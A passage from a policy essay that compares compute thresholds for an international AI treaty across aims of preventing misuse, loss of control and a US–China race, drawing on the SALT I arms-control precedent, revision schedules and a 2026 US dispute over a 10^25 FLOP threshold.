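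An international version would face stronger resistance because auditors would need to see what a company was researching, while inspectors can estimate the size of a training run without knowing that. American companies might open their records to an American auditor but not to a Chinese one, and Chinese companies would have the same concern about American auditors.

A cap on the percentage of compute used for capabilities research also does not limit the total amount. A company that cut its share from 66% to 20% would be using as much compute for this research as before once its total compute had grown 3.3-fold. If two states both kept to 20%, and one had a million chips and the other 100,000, the first could use the equivalent of 200,000 chips for this research and the second 20,000.

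Equal shares would therefore preserve the leader's advantage in compute, and China might reject them for the reason Goldstein and Salib give. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute could put both countries on the same level, but the United States would then have to give up an advantage that its officials say it needs. A limit that covers more of the race makes it harder for the two countries to avoid the question of which should be ahead.

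### Whether an equal number would calm the race

The main advantage of an equal limit on training runs over these alternatives is that both governments could understand it and explain it at home. Neither would have to accept a lower limit than the other. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, on-site inspectors could also make unapproved training runs very hard to hide. Because the limit does not have to mark the point where AI becomes dangerous, states could set it high enough to verify with some confidence.

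States could not set the cap arbitrarily high, because a cap slows development only if developers would otherwise exceed it. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

A cap that restricted the largest runs could slow progress considerably, even if algorithms kept improving. Suppose compute for these runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year while algorithms improved threefold. Together, they would have the same effect as a twelvefold yearly increase in compute. Once the largest runs reached the cap, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and progress that used to take one year would take about 2.3 years (log 12 / log 3).

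Critics can reply that the race would move to algorithms. Companies unable to train larger models would assign more researchers and chips to finding better methods, and Barnett's study suggests that many useful discoveries need little compute. The yearly gain from algorithms would have to rise from threefold to twelvefold to cancel the slowdown in this example completely. AI systems that do much of the research might make such a large increase possible.

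If Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right that AI progress can speed up without much larger training runs, the size of those runs is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. A government that watched only its rival's largest runs could miss the speed-up. Competition over algorithms is also harder to observe than competition over data centres. Each side might suspect the other of hiding a breakthrough, and both would have more reason to steal research secrets.

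An equal cap on training runs would probably slow a race without removing the fear that drives it. The cap would have reassured rivals more when larger training runs were the main visible sign of progress. Now that algorithms contribute so much, rivals would also need some information about each other's research, even if only a rough figure for the total compute each side uses for it.

States could get further evidence by testing each other's models. The US government already evaluates leading Chinese models, and repeated tests could show whether the gap was widening. But tests of released models would miss any stronger ones that a company or government kept for its own use, so a treaty would need rules for reporting those as well.

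## Whether one threshold can serve all three aims

A threshold must meet different requirements for each aim. In the table, a dagger (†) marks an inference, and every other entry comes from the source cited with it.

| | Preventing misuse | Preventing loss of control | Slowing a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the treaty must restrain | Anyone who could publish a dangerous model or train one cheaply † | Scher and colleagues: developers in every country | The United States and China first † |
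| Where the threshold should start | Low enough to cover open-weight models, so about 10^24 FLOP † | Scher and colleagues: a cap at 10^24 FLOP | Wherever it restricts both states and both can check it, so probably 10^25 FLOP or higher † |
| How it should move as algorithms improve | Down, as the capability gets cheaper † | *The Closing Window*: down, if developers could train a dangerous model below it | It can stay the same if both states improve at a similar rate † |
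| What else the treaty needs | Tests before release and control over access † | Scher and colleagues: limits on research and tracking of chips | Some information about total research compute † |

Negotiators might agree on a starting number, since 10^24 FLOP could suit two of the aims and would restrict both sides in a race. They would find it much harder to agree on how the number should change.

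### The case for a common number

Governments can sign the same treaty for different reasons. Scher and colleagues propose a halt mainly to prevent loss of control, but they expect it to reduce other dangers too, including misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states. People who don't worry about misalignment might therefore still support it. One government might fear cyberattacks and another might fear a rival's AI, and both could accept a training limit of 10^24 FLOP without agreeing on which danger is greater.

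According to *The Closing Window*, governments need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it, unless they would accept much less assurance, for example by relying mainly on liability or on companies' own safety reports. States could therefore start registering chips and inspecting data centres before agreeing where to set the threshold.

A lower cap prohibits every training run that a higher one would. At 10^24 FLOP, a cap would match MIRI's proposal, prevent new open models as large as today's leading ones, and hold both great powers to the same limit. At 10^25, the two powers would still share a limit, but it would protect less against misuse and loss of control. At 10^26, a government worried about either danger would have little reason to sign. A compromise on a single cap is therefore most plausible at 10^24, although that cap would also restrict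 AI development the most.

### Where a single number fails

The next table compares caps at the same levels with what each aim needs. The chip counts assume H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Cap (FLOP) | Misuse | Loss of control | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Forbids many harmless models, yet allows biological tools the size of AlphaFold 2 | About right, in MIRI's judgement | Hard to verify, because a 100-day run needs only 290 chips |
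| 10^25 | Too high: all eight open models in Epoch AI's data used less | Ten times MIRI's cap | About right: it restricts leading developers, and a 100-day run needs 2,900 chips |
| 10^26 | Too high: it would also allow GPT-5, by outside estimates | Too high for MIRI: it would allow most of the Claude models released in 2026 | Easiest to verify, but restricts only the largest runs |

No single threshold suits all three aims. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a government concerned only with misuse would give up many useful models when it could instead control the release of the dangerous ones. A government concerned only with its rival would agree to a limit that inspectors might not be able to enforce, and suspicion of secret training runs could keep the race going.

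For each aim, a limit on new training runs would also leave some of the danger unaddressed. People can already download capable open models, companies can keep running the models they have, and a state can carry out a hundred small runs instead of one large one.

Some people who support slower development oppose a halt. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to avoid disaster. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He could support a common trigger but presumably not MIRI's cap.

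Governments that agree on a cap could still disagree when they first review it. Suppose they choose 10^24 FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a government worried about loss of control would want to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to keep the original protection. A government that wanted only an equal limit could accept the existing cap, since its rival would face the same one. If every change needed both governments' consent, the cap would stay at 10^24 FLOP.

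A trigger at 10^24 FLOP would be an easier compromise. It would give regulators early notice of models that might aid misuse, and each state would learn about the other's large runs. But it would not satisfy those who think nobody should train the most dangerous models.

### Missile launchers as a shared measure

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to choose what to count when they began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. Their Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of SALT I, limited launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Researchers had looked hard for limits that each country could verify without entering the other's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The two sides relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with them or deliberately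 hide anything from them.

*Interim Agreement* (The Aerospace Corporation, 2021) provides the text and a summary of the agreement, which let the United States keep its 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including some under construction. The limits on submarine launchers were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but each country had to dismantle older launchers to reach them. Both could install newer missiles, as long as their silos did not grow by more than 10–15%. The United States also wanted to ban mobile land-based launchers because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused, and the agreement did not cover them.

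The SALT I agreement did not limit warheads or bombers (Arms Control Association, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*). Both countries could therefore put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, a technology known as MIRV. The Americans had developed it during a year's delay before the talks, five years ahead of the Soviet Union (encyclopedia article, *SALT Treaties*). This helps explain why the United States could accept fewer launchers. It still had far more warheads and aircraft (Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*).

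Over the next decade the two countries added 12,000 warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. That was roughly three for each of the about 4,070 launchers the agreement allowed in total, although some of the 12,000 may have been bombs for aircraft.

A balance in launchers then became less reassuring. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fired everything could destroy only half of the other side's missiles. With three per missile, the attacker could destroy all 1,000 using 667 missiles and have 333 left. Time argues that multiple warheads thus gave the advantage back to the attacker and made the SALT approach obsolete.

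In 1974 the two governments added a second number. Their framework allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. That year the chief American negotiator, Henry Kissinger, told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully", according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016).

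States can count training compute, as they can launchers, but what each unit can do changes over time. The country with the better technology also has a reason to leave improvements out of the agreement. The United States was ahead in MIRVs in 1972, and a state with better algorithms might likewise prefer to limit only compute. The working paper *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* argues that SALT I spurred the arms race. A compute cap could have a similar effect if developers responded by putting more effort into algorithms.

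Most of the differences make a compute cap harder to maintain. Satellites can photograph silos but cannot count the operations in a training run. A missile can carry only so many warheads, and the limit on silo size helped keep missiles from growing, but nobody knows of a similar limit on how much algorithms can improve. Only a few governments had MIRVs, whereas a published training method is available to everyone. Governments could also agree to dismantle warheads they had already built, but a developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

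SALT I is most relevant to a treaty that addresses an AI race, because a rough balance between two arsenals was useful in itself, even when both were large. A similar balance in AI would not stop a terrorist from using an open model or a company from losing control of its own model.

### Ways to revise a threshold

SALT I was meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated something better. A compute treaty would need a way to change its threshold sooner than that. If efficiency tripled every year, after five years a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what originally took 2.4 × 10^26.

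The treaty could set a fixed schedule that divides the threshold by three every year unless the parties agree otherwise. Neither side could then block a reduction by refusing to discuss it, and companies could plan ahead. However, estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the scheduled threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If it rose only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would be eight times too low, and a cap would needlessly forbid many models.

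Regulators could set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. This would keep the rules focused on leading developers, but the threshold would rise as their runs grew. Suppose that each year the largest runs grow fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient. After two years, the threshold would be 16 times higher and algorithms would be nine times as efficient. A model trained just below the new threshold would be as capable as one that needed about 144 times the original threshold at the start.

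This rule could work for a trigger meant to limit how many companies are affected, but it is a poor way to contain a particular danger. It makes even less sense for a cap, because if nobody could train above a tenth of the previous record, the next record would be at most a tenth as large, and the next cap would shrink with it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because they can miss unknown risks, but proposes using them to adjust the compute threshold. For example, an expert panel might test recent models of different sizes and find that the smallest one with a worrying ability was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With a tenfold safety margin, the panel would set the threshold at 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

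How long that tenfold margin lasts depends on how often the panel meets. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Even if efficiency rose sixtyfold a year, it would only about double in two months. If the panel met yearly, gains at that rate would use up the margin well before the next meeting. Under a cap, though, the panel would have no new models above the threshold to test.

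In Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Governments are more likely to respect a number they chose themselves, but any of them may delay a change that hurts its own companies. Domestic laws often avoid this by delegating the decision, though the delegated power may go unused. The European Commission, for example, can change the EU's threshold without the full approval of Parliament, but the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026.

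The best arrangement is probably a cap that falls on a schedule by default, with a panel that can speed up or slow down the reductions within agreed limits. Raising the cap would need the consent of both leading states. This would protect against loss of control better than ordinary amendment does, because the cap would still fall if the states disagreed. But a state that cared mainly about the race would have to accept steadily tighter limits it did not need, and might refuse to join.

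### When the threshold reaches small clusters

Lowering the threshold by any method eventually takes it below what inspectors can monitor. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

The table shows how long it would take before 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could reach the lowered threshold by running for 100 days. The calculation assumes that states lower the threshold exactly as fast as algorithms improve and that chips run at 40% utilisation.

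| Starting threshold (FLOP) | Efficiency rises 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 6.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 10^25 | 4.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^24 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |

Faster chips would shorten all these times, and a developer willing to wait more than 100 days could use fewer chips. Verification would also become unreliable well before this point, because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for runs of about 10^25 FLOP or more.

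A low starting threshold gives more protection at first but leaves less room for later reductions. This is a serious problem for treaties meant to prevent misuse or loss of control, because both aims require the threshold to keep falling. A treaty that addresses an AI race could leave the threshold at a level that inspectors can still check.

States could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, which would bring many more universities and companies under inspection. *The Closing Window* also considers measures against developers who spread one large run over several small clusters, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. These measures would not help once a single small cluster was enough for the whole run. The paper therefore predicts that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for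 more than a few months.

### The US dispute over 10^25

A dispute in Washington gives some idea of the political opposition that lowering a threshold can provoke. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommended federal rules for developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of California's threshold. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

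Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundred times below the training compute of leading models, which it puts at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Sacks also argued that safety rules might give large companies an advantage because they could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

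Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as chips get cheaper. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million at MIRI's price, and would cost about $2.5 million in a little over four years if the recent trend in chip prices continued.

The hundredfold gap is less convincing. According to Sam McCandlish, most of this year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold set just below 10^27 to spare smaller companies would miss all of these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

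Anthropic's June framework also has a company-size test, which would cover a developer only if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained one model above 10^25 FLOP would normally be exempt. Sacks's warning is more plausible if the October draft dropped this test, because with the test the draft would not cover most of Silicon Valley any time soon.

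Safety advocates criticized the same draft for the opposite reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. They also complained that the draft set no standards for outside evaluators, who might compete to offer the easiest checks. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

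The dispute is only modest evidence about a treaty, because it concerns one domestic proposal and Sacks might have opposed other rules too. But Anthropic proposed only one tenfold reduction from California's figure, and its proposal would not have banned training above the new threshold. If efficiency tripled each year, a treaty would need another tenfold reduction about every two years to keep covering the same capability. Under a cap, each reduction would also outlaw training runs that had been legal, so opposition would probably be stronger.

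### Adding other tests

A treaty could have several thresholds. For example, it could require safety tests above 10^24 FLOP to prevent misuse, and forbid training above a higher number to prevent loss of control. But MIRI's cap is also 10^24, which would leave no new models to test between the two thresholds. Having several thresholds can settle the disagreement over where to set the limit only if people worried about loss of control accept a higher cap, such as Aguirre's 10^27.

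Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, define their tiers by risk instead. Only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Regulators would not need to lower these tiers as algorithms improved. But they would have to judge a model's risk before training, and compute thresholds are used because that is difficult.

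An extra test can narrow or widen a treaty's coverage, depending on how the treaty combines it with the compute threshold. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it meets both the compute test and the size test, so the size test reduces the number of companies covered. The EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, so its second test adds models.

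Requiring both tests makes sense if the main concern is the burden on small companies, but it leaves gaps. A company with little revenue and a research budget of $900 million could afford several runs of 10^26 FLOP and remain exempt under Anthropic's definition. A small company could also publish a dangerous open model. Covering any model that meets either a compute test or a capability test would be safer for preventing misuse or loss of control. Anthropic says that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

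Capability tests also have limits. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer difficult biology questions and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests more realistic evidence, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make one with the model's help. Such trials would give governments a better reason to block a release, but they take time and come after training.

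In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty that combines a compute threshold with audits of each developer's models, information security and management practices. AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have the power to pause development.

A compute threshold combined with security and model audits could serve all three aims better than a threshold alone. Security audits would make it harder for criminals to steal a model, and model audits could reveal dangerous abilities during training. Each state would also learn something about its rival's most advanced projects. The threshold would not have to mark the exact point where models become dangerous, because auditors would judge which models are dangerous.

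The design of a conditional treaty still depends on what counts as an unacceptable risk and who has to prove it. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would have to prove the danger in court, whereas Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide evidence that a model is safe. A treaty that put the burden on governments would probably stop only the most obvious dangers. Putting it on developers would amount to a cap if nobody could yet prove that a powerful model was safe.

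A pause could also upset the balance between states. If the institutes stopped an American project while a Chinese one continued, the United States would have a strong reason to ignore the decision or leave the treaty, as would China in the reverse case. The treaty could instead require every project above the same compute level to pause until the institutes understood the problem. Neither country would then gain from the other's pause, but a fault in one company's model could halt work in both.
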